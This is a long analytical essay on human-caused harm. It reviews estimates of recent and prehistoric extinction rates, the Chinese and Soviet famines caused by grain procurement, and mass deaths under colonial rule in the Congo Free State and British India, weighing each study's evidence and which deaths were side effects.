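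Del Monte-Luna, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *A review of recent and future marine extinctions*, found only 20 to 24 marine extinctions in the past 500 years. Dividing 24 by 1.8 million species and 500 years gives 0.03 E/MSY, which is below the background range of 0.1 to 1 for marine fossils. This rate is almost certainly too low, because the 1.8 million includes species that nobody has described, whose extinctions nobody could have recorded.

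### Whether extinctions are speeding up

Ceballos and colleagues counted 338 vertebrate extinctions since 1500, with 140 in the 400 years to 1900 and 198 in the next 114 years. The yearly rate therefore rose about fivefold. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction was under way, after the five that palaeontologists usually recognise.

Better records probably explain part of the rise. All 66 of the fish extinctions and 32 of the 34 amphibian extinctions date from after 1900, but more fish and amphibians probably died out unrecorded in the previous four centuries. Naturalists have recorded birds and mammals for longer. In the same counts, the yearly extinction rate after 1900 was about 2.4 times the earlier rate for birds and 2.9 times for mammals.

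Two of these researchers, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023), later studied genera, which are groups of closely related species. In *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, they reported that 73 of about 5,400 genera of land vertebrates had disappeared since 1500, compared with two expected at the background rate. They described the losses as "rapidly accelerating" and a threat to civilisation. Their estimate that genera were lost at 35 times the background rate depends on a background rate for mammals, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky gave them in a personal communication and which they also applied to birds, reptiles and amphibians.

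Wiens and Saban (2025) disagreed in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. They found that 102 (0.45%) of the 22,760 plant and animal genera assessed for the Red List had gone extinct. About 80% of the lost genera contained only one species, and 76% lived only on islands, where about 20% of species live. The decades with the most extinctions were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

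The figures of 35 times and 0.45% are compatible because the first compares the extinction rate with its normal level and the second is the share lost so far. If the normal rate is very low, a rate many times higher can still have removed little. Even among the land vertebrates that Ceballos and Ehrlich studied, the 73 lost genera are only 1.4% of the total.

The disagreement about acceleration is more direct. Ceballos and Ehrlich looked at the running total of lost genera, which keeps rising even when the yearly rate falls. Wiens and Saban counted the losses in each period. The rate rose from the 1500s to the 1900s when measured by century, but measuring by decade shows that it peaked about 100 years ago and then declined.

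Some of that decline could be unreal, because biologists may wait decades before declaring a missing species extinct. Wiens and Saban doubt that this delay explains a decline lasting a century. When they added 37 genera that the Red List considers possibly extinct, the same three decades still had the highest extinction rates, although the rates for some decades since the 1960s came closer to theirs. They suggest that conservation has saved some birds and mammals, and that many of the most vulnerable genera had already gone extinct.

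The case against an acceleration in extinctions is fairly strong for genera of birds and mammals, but much weaker for insects, because assessors have looked at only 2,532 of about 89,000 insect genera. Counting genera can also hide many species extinctions. An average amphibian genus contains 14.5 species, and it isn't counted as extinct until all of them are. The fungus that has killed so many frogs could therefore wipe out many species before it much affected the count of genera.

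### What would count as a mass extinction

The argument is partly about how to define a mass extinction. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* (Linke and Clements, 2024) compares two widely used definitions. In 1986 the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski defined it as a "substantial increase" in extinction among more than one widespread group over a "relatively short" interval. Other researchers later found that 18 intervals in the fossil record met this definition, including the five usually recognised. In 2011 Barnosky and colleagues proposed a threshold of at least 75% of species becoming extinct within two million years.

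The share of species lost since 1500 is far below 75%. The biologist Robert Cowie, who takes the current losses very seriously, told AFP (2023) that by an "arbitrary" definition a sixth mass extinction had not yet happened. He added that one would happen if species kept dying out at the current rate or faster.

That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because two million years is a long time. At a constant rate of μ E/MSY, the share of today's species left after t million years is e^(−μt). At 27 E/MSY, three-quarters of mammal species would be gone in about 51,000 years. At the background rate of 1.8, this would take about 770,000 years, although new species would normally replace those lost. Counting only extinctions therefore can't distinguish a mass extinction from ordinary turnover over such a long period.

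Hatfield and colleagues avoid a simple yes or no by comparing the losses of the past 130,000 years with earlier events.

| Event | Group | Genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, 66 million years ago | All groups | 40% |
| Late Eocene, before about 34 million years ago | Marine animals | 16% |
| End of the Pliocene, 2.6 million years ago | Large marine animals | 36% |
| Past 130,000 years | Mammals | 11% |
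| Past 130,000 years | Mammals over 45 kg | 43% |

The rows cover different animals and lengths of time, so the comparison is rough. Hatfield and colleagues conclude that human-caused losses are still far smaller than those after the asteroid impact, but have probably exceeded those in most other events of the past 66 million years. The main exception may be the transition from the Eocene to the Oligocene, when the climate cooled and mammals died out on several continents. That transition seems to have taken a million years or more.

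Whether current losses reach 75% depends on what happens after the most endangered species are gone. Barnosky and colleagues calculated that if every threatened species died out within a century and that pace continued, land amphibians, birds and mammals would lose 75% of their species in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, and that pace continued, it would take 4,450 to 11,330 years. Both results require species that are safe today to start disappearing as fast as the endangered ones. According to Hatfield and colleagues, no projection based on known threats reaches 75%.

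### Why past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones

A separate study by Saban and Wiens examined 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Stolte (2025) reports in a University of Arizona news article, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, that the extinction rate for plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects) peaked about a century ago. Most of the extinct species lived on islands, where introduced animals were the main cause of extinction. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens therefore warn against using past extinction rates to predict future ones.

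Their warning applies to optimistic forecasts too. If the causes of extinction have changed, a century of falling rates on islands is weak evidence that few mainland species will die out. Forecasts also depend heavily on the method used. Andermann and colleagues projected about 30 more mammal extinctions by 2100 if the current rate continued. When they instead assigned each species a risk based on its Red List status and allowed for trends in that status, they projected 558, nearly a tenth of all mammal species.

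The higher figure assumes that the Red List's categories predict extinction well over several decades, which is uncertain. But many species are in danger. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven, 2020) identified 515 species of land vertebrates with fewer than 1,000 individuals left, more than half of them with 250 or fewer. Almost half of the 515 live on continents. Ceballos and his colleagues expect extinctions to accelerate because human numbers and consumption are growing, and because the loss of one species can doom others that depend on it. If all 515 died out by 2050, the decline that Wiens and Saban found would clearly have ended, but conservationists can still save some of them.

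### Extinctions that nobody recorded

Every count so far leaves out species that vanished before anyone described them. In *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) estimated how many such bird species there were. For 69 island groups, they modelled how the number of extinct bird species found as fossils depended on the islands' environment and on how thoroughly researchers had studied them. They then predicted how many extinct species researchers would have found if they had studied every group as thoroughly as New Zealand.

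Cooke and colleagues estimate that about 1,430 bird species have gone extinct in the past 126,000 years, with a range of 1,327 to 1,544, or roughly one bird species in nine. Of these, 788 are undiscovered, so the estimated total is more than double the known one. They assumed that no extinct birds had been missed on continents, in New Zealand or since written records began, so any that were missed would raise the total. For the Pacific alone, they estimate 875 extinctions, towards the lower end of earlier estimates, which run from about 800 to more than 2,000.

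With the missing birds included, the bird extinction rate probably peaked around the year 1300 at about 160 E/MSY, or 80 times a background of 2, as people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. They cleared forest, hunted, and brought rats, pigs and dogs. A record that begins in 1500 misses this peak and makes the later losses look like a steady climb from a low level. However, Cooke and colleagues cite another study that includes the extinction debt and puts the present rate at 217 E/MSY, above the 1300 peak.

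Invertebrate extinctions are much harder to estimate. In 2022, Cowie and colleagues extrapolated from molluscs to all 2 million or so known species and concluded that 150,000 to 260,000 had died out since 1500. That would be 7.5% to 13% of known species, or 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Del Monte-Luna and colleagues note that the upper limit may be too high.

The main uncertainty is whether molluscs are typical. Many land snails, like *Partula*, live on a single island and are unusually easy to wipe out. Wiens and Saban found that 0.77% of assessed mollusc genera had gone extinct but only 0.16% of assessed insect genera. If species follow the same pattern, extrapolating from molluscs would overstate insect losses almost fivefold. Assessors have evaluated so few insects that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Wiens and Saban suspect that assessors looked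 first at insects already known to be extinct, which would make even 0.16% too high.

The number of extinctions since 1500 is almost certainly well above the roughly 1,000 on the Red List, because assessors have not examined most invertebrates. It could be tens of thousands or more, but the evidence is too weak to treat 150,000 as a minimum.

### The large mammals that disappeared as people spread

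Most known mammal extinctions happened before written records. Andermann and colleagues count 351 species lost in the past 126,000 years, 271 of them before 1500. Large animals suffered most. They list two survivors among the 17 species of elephants and their relatives alive at the start of that period. According to Hatfield and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of the genera of land animals weighing more than 44 kg had died out by 11,700 years ago.

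Researchers have argued for decades about whether people or ice-age climate change caused these losses. Andermann and colleagues tested both explanations by simulating the number of mammal species over time. When they tied the extinction rate to the size of the human population, the simulation matched the actual numbers with 96% accuracy. Tying it to global temperature gave 64% accuracy, which is hardly better than the 59% they got by assuming a constant rate.

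Those scores probably overstate the evidence that people caused the extinctions. The human population and the total number of extinct species both rose over the period, so anything else that rose steadily might have fitted well too. A global temperature curve also misses regional droughts and changes in vegetation that could have killed off particular species.

The timing on separate continents is better evidence. In North America, extinctions increased between about 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, and people reached the Americas between 24,000 and 12,000 years ago. In Australia, extinctions increased earlier, between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago, around when people arrived there, and no major change in climate is known from that time. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside early humans, lost few species. A single global change in climate would not easily produce this pattern.

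The evidence has gaps, however. One of the two statistical models that fit the Australian data puts the only increase within the past few centuries. In the Americas, people arrived around the time the last ice age was ending, which makes it hard to separate their effects from those of the changing climate. People probably played a large part overall, but climate may well have weakened some species first or finished off others.

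Hunters can wipe out a slow-breeding animal without killing many at once. Suppose a population can grow by 3% a year and hunters kill 4%. It then shrinks by about 1% a year, and 1,000 animals dwindle to one in just under 700 years. Hunters would kill only 40 animals in the first year, and no generation would see a dramatic collapse. Some archaeologists object that they have found too little evidence of hunting to explain extinctions across whole continents, but such hunting could easily leave few kill sites to find.

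In the past few thousand years, extinction rates have also risen among smaller mammals such as rodents and primates. Andermann and colleagues attribute this mainly to people clearing land rather than to hunting.

### Whether hunting to extinction is a side effect

Whether these hunters caused harm as a side effect depends on whether we mean harm to each animal or to the species. They killed each mammoth on purpose, as a means to an end, but the extinction of the species was a side effect, as with the sea mink.

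Like the rats on Big South Cape, hunters who lived mostly on other food could keep killing mammoths even when few were left. A hunter in one valley also could not know how many mammoths remained elsewhere.

Some losses may belong in other categories. If people killed big cats to protect themselves or their children, wiping out a local population would have been a targeted attack, because they wanted those animals gone. Predators that starved because people had eaten their prey were victims of displacement, even if people never hunted them. The fossil record rarely shows which of these happened to a particular species.

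A stricter definition of side-effect harm could exclude all hunting, because the hunter means to kill. This would remove many of the large mammals from the record but leave much of the rest. In Szabo and colleagues' figures, nearly half of bird extinctions since 1500 have no recorded link to hunting.

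## Famines caused by state grain procurement

Governments have also starved people while pursuing other goals. China's famine of 1959–1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history, and the Soviet famine of 1932–1933 killed at least five million. In both, officials took grain from the peasants who grew it to feed the towns, pay for imported machinery and fill state reserves. China's leaders do not seem to have wanted the peasants dead, but historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant to starve Ukrainians.

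### How China's government collected grain

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled almost all the country's food. It had banned private markets and private stores of grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move elsewhere to find food. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and to raise harvests through huge collective farms.

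*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how China's grain procurement quotas worked. The government aimed to take all the grain that peasants did not need for food or seed. It set each region's quota at the start of the year, based on the harvest it expected, and collected the grain in the autumn. Officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based their expectations on figures at least two years old. About seven people in Beijing made nearly all the decisions.

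Local officials had reasons both to underreport harvests, which kept grain in the village, and to overreport them, which pleased their superiors. The government campaigned against villages that hid grain, and a purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who could have checked the figures. During the Great Leap, officials greatly overstated harvests. Any exaggeration that went undetected raised later quotas.

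In 1959 grain output per person fell by about 15%, partly because the government had moved workers from farms to industry. Yet the share of the harvest that officials collected was about 28% higher than in 1958. Exports were only about 2% of output in the late 1950s, but the economists Bingjing Li and Hiroyuki Kasahara found in 2020 that these exports made the famine worse.

The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959, before the autumn grain collection. Mao dismissed him and began purging officials accused of similar views, so reporting a shortage became dangerous just when the government most needed such reports. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government began to respond systematically only that summer. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and started importing more grain than it exported.

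### Why estimates of the death toll differ

The demographer Ansley Coale put the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine at 16.5 million in 1981, Judith Banister at 30 million in 1987 and the historian Frank Dikötter at 45 million in 2010. The World Peace Foundation's famine database gives a central estimate of 36 million.

Researchers calculate the famine's death toll by estimating how many people died and subtracting the number who would have died anyway. Both figures are uncertain. Many deaths went unregistered, and death rates had been falling before the famine, so the second figure depends on how much further researchers assume they would have fallen.

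Estimates of the death toll also depend on the choice of records. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the death rate in 1960 was about double its 1957 level in provincial records but triple in county records. In a country of 650 million people with a normal rate of 11 deaths per 1,000, a doubling means about 7 million extra deaths that year and a tripling about 14 million. The county records come mainly from rural areas, which suffered most, so applying them to the whole country would overstate the toll. The provincial records may understate it, because the government played down the deaths.

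### More deaths where more food grew

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state collected grain in 1959, rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories each per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth and 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure is doubtful, since few people could live on so little for months, but the average was also above 1,871. If these figures are roughly right, millions starved because the remaining grain was very unevenly spread across the countryside.

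One would expect the worst famine where the least food grew. In China, death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, a pattern that did not appear in other years. Meng and colleagues explain it with an invented country in which each of three regions needs 100 tons of food:

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
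| Fixed quota taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest of 336 tons is enough to feed everyone. But Region A loses 50 tons to the weather and Region B loses 34, while the quotas stay the same, so Region A is the only region to go hungry even though it grows the most food.

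To measure the effect in 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected based on earlier years and subtracted the actual harvest. Death rates were higher when this gap was larger. They conclude that inflexible quotas explain 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, or about 5 to 19 million people, depending on which estimate of the total death toll is used. This includes deaths from slow relief, because the same lack of information that led officials to take too much grain also delayed their response.

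False statistics are unlikely to have created the pattern. In the 1990 census, counties with better natural conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born during the famine, and the officials of 1959 could not have falsified those figures.

The planners had meant to leave peasants enough food to work, and starving peasants grew less grain in 1960. Even an official who cared only about grain therefore had a reason to keep them alive. But this did little to protect the peasants while the government overestimated the harvest and punished people who corrected the estimates.

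### The campaign against sparrows

Part of the fall in the harvest began with the deliberate killing of sparrows. In 1958 the government told people to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows, the last because they ate grain. People smashed nests and eggs, shot sparrows with slingshots and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years, and the birds all but disappeared from most of the country.

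Sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao about this before the campaign. He cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 but had to import new birds after outbreaks of insects.

Frank and colleagues compared places by how well they suited sparrows, a method also used in the study of India's vultures, which shares an author. Before the campaign, suitability had no clear relationship with harvests. Afterwards, a one-standard-deviation increase in suitability was associated with a further fall of 5.3% in rice yields and 8.7% in wheat yields. They attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of sparrows.

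Officials worsened the famine by raising grain procurement quotas in counties with habitat suited to sparrows. They apparently expected larger harvests there once the birds were gone.

The study has no county records of insect outbreaks, so it infers the damage from how different crops did. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to these pests, did better in the sparrow counties. This fits the insect explanation, but the state did not collect sweet potatoes, which gave farmers another reason to plant them.

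Zhu had anticipated the insect problem and Mao overruled him, although VoxDev, in an article on the study, blames a failure to anticipate second-order effects. After a further report from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests in March 1960. The campaign killed sparrows deliberately in order to produce more grain, and the human deaths were a side effect that defeated this purpose.

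### The dispute over Ukraine

From 1929, Stalin's government forced Soviet peasants into collective farms, which made their grain easier to collect. Grain exports paid for machinery for new factories. Many peasants resisted, and between 1929 and 1932 the Soviet Union lost about 40% of its horses and cattle. Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The famine that followed killed between 2.6 and 3.9 million people there, about 8% to 12% of the population. Ukraine's death rate was at least four times Russia's.

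In *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) argue that Stalin put industrialisation before peasants' lives but did not set out to starve them. They found no hint of a starvation policy in the leaders' secret decisions or letters. As the harvest failed, the government cut the amount of grain it planned to take from Ukraine's peasants from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. It had planned to export 6.2 million tons of grain but cut exports from 4.8 million tons to 1.8 million. Between February and July 1933, the leadership issued 35 secret decisions that sent small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus, though town dwellers were hungry too.

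Those concessions were far from enough. Stalin did not ask for foreign grain, and he introduced the death penalty for stealing grain from collective farms. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates that rural Ukrainians each needed 0.778 kg of grain a day. At that rate, even the reduced exports could have fed about 6.3 million people for a year.

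Other historians, including Robert Conquest (1986) and Anne Applebaum (*Red Famine*, 2017), have described the famine as terror that the Soviet government deliberately used against Ukraine. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government could "lose Ukraine". That December the leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists in the Communist Party of sabotaging the grain collection. Officials seized food other than grain from villages that missed their quotas, and in January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to peasants trying to leave.

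Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. In a 2003 letter to Davies and Wheatcroft, Conquest wrote that he did not believe Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine. He thought Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first, "thus consciously abetting it".

Markevich and colleagues tested the dispute with statistics from Soviet archives. They first estimated how much grain there was for each person after the 1932 harvest:

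| Population and use of grain | Kg per person per day |
|---|---|
| Rural Ukraine, actual | 0.50 |
| Rural Ukraine, estimated need | 0.78 |
| Rural Ukraine, if officials had taken nothing | 1.01 |
| All of Ukraine, if its grain had stayed there | 0.79 |
| Other Soviet republics, without Ukraine's grain | 1.00 |

On these figures, the government could have left Ukraine's grain in Ukraine without causing famine elsewhere. Ukraine's margin is small, and storage losses could eliminate it, but the estimated need includes enough food for hard work, not just survival.

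In a comparison of 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus, a wholly Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in the famine than a province with a similar expected harvest and no Ukrainians. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. The same pattern appeared among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine, but not among other minorities or in the Russian famine of 1892, which makes it hard to blame the extra deaths on lasting features of Ukrainian farming or society.

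In 1932 officials also took a larger share of the harvest from provinces with a higher proportion of Ukrainians. The share was 18 percentage points higher in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics.

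These percentages are rough because no records give deaths by ethnic group. The model also predicts only 1.51 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates. Collectivisation may account for some of the pattern. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* reports that, within Ukraine, districts that were more collectivised had higher death rates than otherwise similar ones. The historian Mark Tauger, who stresses natural causes of the poor harvest, rejects the data behind Naumenko's earlier papers on the famine, calling her evidence "invalid and incorrect" in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*.

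Meng and colleagues suggested in 2015 that inflexible quotas might explain the Soviet famine as well as the Chinese one. The later research, which shares an author with that study, makes it unlikely that quotas are the whole explanation. A rigid quota can starve a productive region regardless of who lives there, but it does not explain why officials took more grain from Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests.

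There is strong evidence that Soviet policy discriminated against Ukrainians, but only weak evidence that Stalin planned mass death years in advance. The government's 1928 plan already left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production target, but it assumed harvests large enough to feed everyone. Markevich and colleagues therefore leave open when the leaders decided to let Ukrainians die. The leaders may have intended it from the start, or they may have meant only to punish Ukrainians with smaller surpluses and then refused to relent when the harvest failed.

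### Four degrees of responsibility

The lawyer David Marcus proposed a scale for judging such cases. Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, divides governments' conduct into four degrees:

- **First degree:** officials deliberately use hunger to destroy a population.
- **Second degree:** they recklessly continue policies that they have learned are causing mass starvation.
- **Third degree:** they could respond to a food crisis but are indifferent to it, a charge that historians also bring against colonial governments.
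- **Fourth degree:** they are too incompetent or corrupt to respond effectively.

Marcus treats only the first two as crimes. Dannenbaum reports that the members of the International Criminal Court have since extended the war crime of starving civilians to civil wars. That change would not have covered either of these famines, which happened in peacetime.

China's famine began near the fourth degree. In 1958 the leaders may have believed in record harvests, and they had no quick way to check. This excuse is much weaker after July 1959, when Peng warned Mao. Mao then had reason to investigate before the autumn collection, but he punished Peng, which fits the second degree. A village official who filled a quota under threat of punishment had far less choice. The relief of 1961 came very late, but it is hard to reconcile with a wish to exterminate the peasants.

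The Soviet government received reports of starvation after the poor harvest of 1931 but did not reduce its grain collections. By August 1932 Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov had reported a real risk of famine, and several regional officials had written to Stalin that their quotas would cause one. Continuing to collect grain by force after these warnings was at least reckless, even though the government lowered the quotas. Marcus also sees first-degree conduct in the famine, because the government prevented starving people from leaving to find food.

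That verdict depends on what "deliberate" means. Marcus says that a first-degree crime requires someone to create or prolong starvation "knowingly", but also describes the culprit as determined to exterminate a population. Closing the borders in January 1933 easily meets the first description, but it meets the second only if the leaders did it so that the peasants would die, rather than to keep them on their farms or to stop news of the famine from spreading.

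A ruler who learns that a policy is killing people and continues it becomes more culpable, but the deaths can still be a side effect. Grain taken to pay for machinery would have bought just as much if the peasants had found other food, so their deaths did not serve that purpose. However, if Stalin used hunger to break Ukrainian resistance, the suffering was a chosen means, and harm that began as a side effect became a targeted attack.

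## Forced labour and famine under colonial rule

Colonial governments also caused mass deaths while pursuing revenue, low spending or victory in war. In the Congo Free State (1885–1908), companies forced villagers to collect rubber, and hunger and disease followed. In British India, officials limited spending on famine relief in 1876–1878 and put the war ahead of feeding rural Bengal in 1943. Some historians see racial contempt or deliberate harm in these episodes, so indifference may not fully explain the officials' conduct.

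### The rubber quotas of the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium gained the Congo as a personal colony in 1885, partly by promising to end the slave trade there. Running it cost more than he could easily raise. When the pneumatic tyre caused a rubber boom, he declared most of the rubber forests state property and leased large areas to private companies. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated from 1892.

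One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded a tax of about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Agents earned more if they delivered more rubber. Armed guards enforced the quotas. The companies recruited most of these guards from other regions so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers. If a man fell short, guards might flog or kill him, or hold his family hostage until he delivered. In July 1902, agents imprisoned 44 chiefs from the villages around one post. Soldiers had to hand in a severed human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it.

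The rubber came from a wild vine that was easily damaged. Men in one area spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest to meet a quota of about 4 kg, or 0.4 kg a day. If the nearest vines died and a man could find only 0.3 kg a day, the same quota would take him more than 13 days, leaving less than one day for his own crops. Agents based the quota on the number of men, not the number of vines, so it stayed the same as rubber became scarce. Similarly, China's grain quotas did not adjust to a bad harvest.

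Villagers neglected their fields and went hungry, and guards took their livestock. Roes (2010) adds in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* that smallpox and sleeping sickness spread along the state's transport routes among people already weakened by hunger and overwork. In 1903 the government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but it had little means of enforcing the limit and told officials that revenue should keep rising.

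### Which deaths served the quota

The hostage-taking, floggings and shootings were targeted attacks, because the companies relied on them to get the rubber. Deaths from hunger in villages with neglected fields were a side effect, because they brought in no rubber and could leave the companies with fewer collectors. But when soldiers burned crops to punish a village, they caused hunger deliberately.

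Some of the violence came from malice rather than indifference, and did not serve the quota. Roes argues that agents and guards were not simply maximising profit, and that some used their unchecked power for sexual or sadistic purposes. Many Europeans in the Congo despised Africans, and the courts punished crimes against Africans lightly.

At least one senior official threatened extermination. After people from Inongo cut down rubber vines, the district commissioner Jules Jacques called for beating them into "absolute submission or complete extinction". He made the threat because they were obstructing rubber collection, so killing them would have been a means of meeting the quota. Historians who reject comparisons with the Holocaust point out that nobody planned a large-scale extermination in advance. Roes takes this objection seriously but still sees links between the violence and European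 ideas about race.

### How many people the Congo lost

Nobody attempted a census of the whole territory until the 1920s, so every estimate of the population loss depends on a guess about how many people lived there before. According to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, modern estimates range from 1.2 million to 10 million.

The journalist Adam Hochschild popularised the highest figure in his 1998 book *King Leopold's Ghost*. He explained in The American Conservative that a commission of the colonial government had judged the population "reduced by half" between 1880 and 1920, and that the historian Jan Vansina agreed. Officials put the population at about ten million in 1924, so a fall of half would mean a loss of about ten million. The weak point is the estimate that the population halved, which rests on the judgement of informed people rather than a comparison of two counts.

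Other estimates are much lower. An exhibition at the Tervuren museum in Belgium suggested a loss of 20%, and a letter defending the exhibition in The New York Review of Books noted that the campaigner E. D. Morel had given a similar figure in 1907. If ten million people remained, a 20% loss would be 2.5 million. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) cites an estimate by Ewout Frankema and Morten Jerven of 1.89 million, or 19%, between 1890 and 1920. Frankema and Jerven worked backwards from later population figures, so their result depends on the growth rates they assumed.

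None of these figures is a count of deaths under Leopold. The period from 1880 to 1920 includes slave raids before his rule and the influenza pandemic after it, and a population also shrinks when people flee or have fewer children. But epidemics alone are a poor explanation, because Roes reports sharp declines in areas that the major epidemics did not reach. The population also fell outside the rubber areas. The total loss was probably in the millions, but the evidence is too weak to choose between estimates of two million and ten million.

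### Lasting damage in the concession areas

Lowes and Montero measured the long-term effects by comparing people living just inside and just outside the old concession boundaries. The boundaries followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages on either side should have been similar before 1892. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people outside (the average was 5.1) and about a quarter less wealth. Women and children inside were also shorter for their age.

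The schooling estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.6 years. Lowes and Montero also tested the borders of other river basins and mostly found smaller effects, which suggests that the concessions, rather than geography, caused the damage. Villages just outside the concessions also suffered under Leopold's rule, so the comparison measures only the harm the concessions added.

Village chiefs may be part of the explanation. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in a town near the border and found that chiefs in villages inside the old concessions are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They also provide fewer services, such as maintaining roads and schools. People with roots in those villages were more trusting and more willing to share income, perhaps because their ancestors had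 to rely on one another.

### Why the companies used up their own workforce

Abir had a 30-year lease and Anversoise a 50-year one, so both companies should have had a reason to keep the vines and the villagers alive. But the agents who ran the posts changed often. Suppose careful tapping would yield 40 tonnes of rubber a year for 20 years, while stripping the forest would yield 100 tonnes a year for three years and nothing afterwards. The company would get 800 tonnes from careful tapping and only 300 from stripping. An agent who expected to leave after three years would earn bonuses on 120 tonnes if he tapped carefully and on 300 if he stripped the forest, so he would strip it.

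The company might have agreed with him. Rubber plantations abroad were about to compete with the Congo and push down the price. If the company expected wild rubber to become worthless after five years, it would have preferred stripping, which would bring in 300 tonnes by then, to careful tapping, which would bring in only 200. So a long lease protects workers only if their employer expects to need them later.

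Leopold also wanted money quickly, first to keep the colony solvent and later for his other imperial projects. He pressed officials to raise production but spent little on supervising them. Hochschild says conditions improved around 1920, when the Belgian authorities realised that forced labour would soon leave them without workers. Self-interest eventually restrained the colonial government, but only after decades of population loss.

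### Exhaustion and publicity

By 1905 the wild rubber in the upper Congo had almost run out, and Abir and Anversoise left the following year. Roes lists dwindling rubber, depopulation and African resistance among the reasons the rubber regime ended in some areas before Belgium took over the colony.

Publicity mattered more for the change of government. Africans testified to missionaries, foreign consuls and an official commission of inquiry, and campaigners in Britain used such evidence to turn the Congo into an international scandal. Under this pressure, Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908 and began replacing forced labour with cash taxes. But forced rubber collection continued after annexation in regions such as Kasai, and *After Red Rubber* describes violence by concession companies and the army in another district between 1908 and 1914.

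### The Indian famine of 1876–1878

The monsoon failed across much of southern India in 1876, and 1877 was the country's driest year in over a century of records. Estimates of the death toll range from about six million to ten million. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy blames geography and the weather in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*. The Deccan plateau had no rivers fed by Himalayan snow, so when the rains failed, crops died and people caught cholera from infected water. He adds that upper castes kept poorer people away from safe water in a second article, *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023).

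In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, a reply to Roy, Sullivan and Hickel argue that India grew enough food for everyone but that British policy kept people from getting it. The government kept collecting taxes and allowed grain exports during the drought. It gave relief to only a small fraction of the population, and most recipients had to do hard labour for it. Sullivan and Hickel also say that the viceroy, Lord Lytton, banned private charity.

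Roy cites a 1987 study by the economist Martin Ravallion, which found that India's food exports usually fell after a bad harvest, which helped stabilise supplies. This is good evidence against blaming exports for hunger in general, but it does not show that exports were harmless in this famine. The historian Mike Davis reports that merchants shipped a record 320,000 tons of wheat to Europe in 1877–78. At half a kilogram per person a day, that would have fed nearly 1.8 million people for a year, though someone would have had to pay for it and move it south.

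The wages on relief works show the government's priorities most clearly. In 1874 the official Richard Temple imported nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma during a drought in Bihar, and very few people starved. His superiors criticised the expense. When the government sent Temple to Madras in 1877, he cut the daily wage for men on relief works to a pound of grain and a little cash. Davis puts this ration at 1,627 calories, far too little for a man doing heavy labour. Officials raised the wage within months, after the sanitary commissioner of Madras protested.

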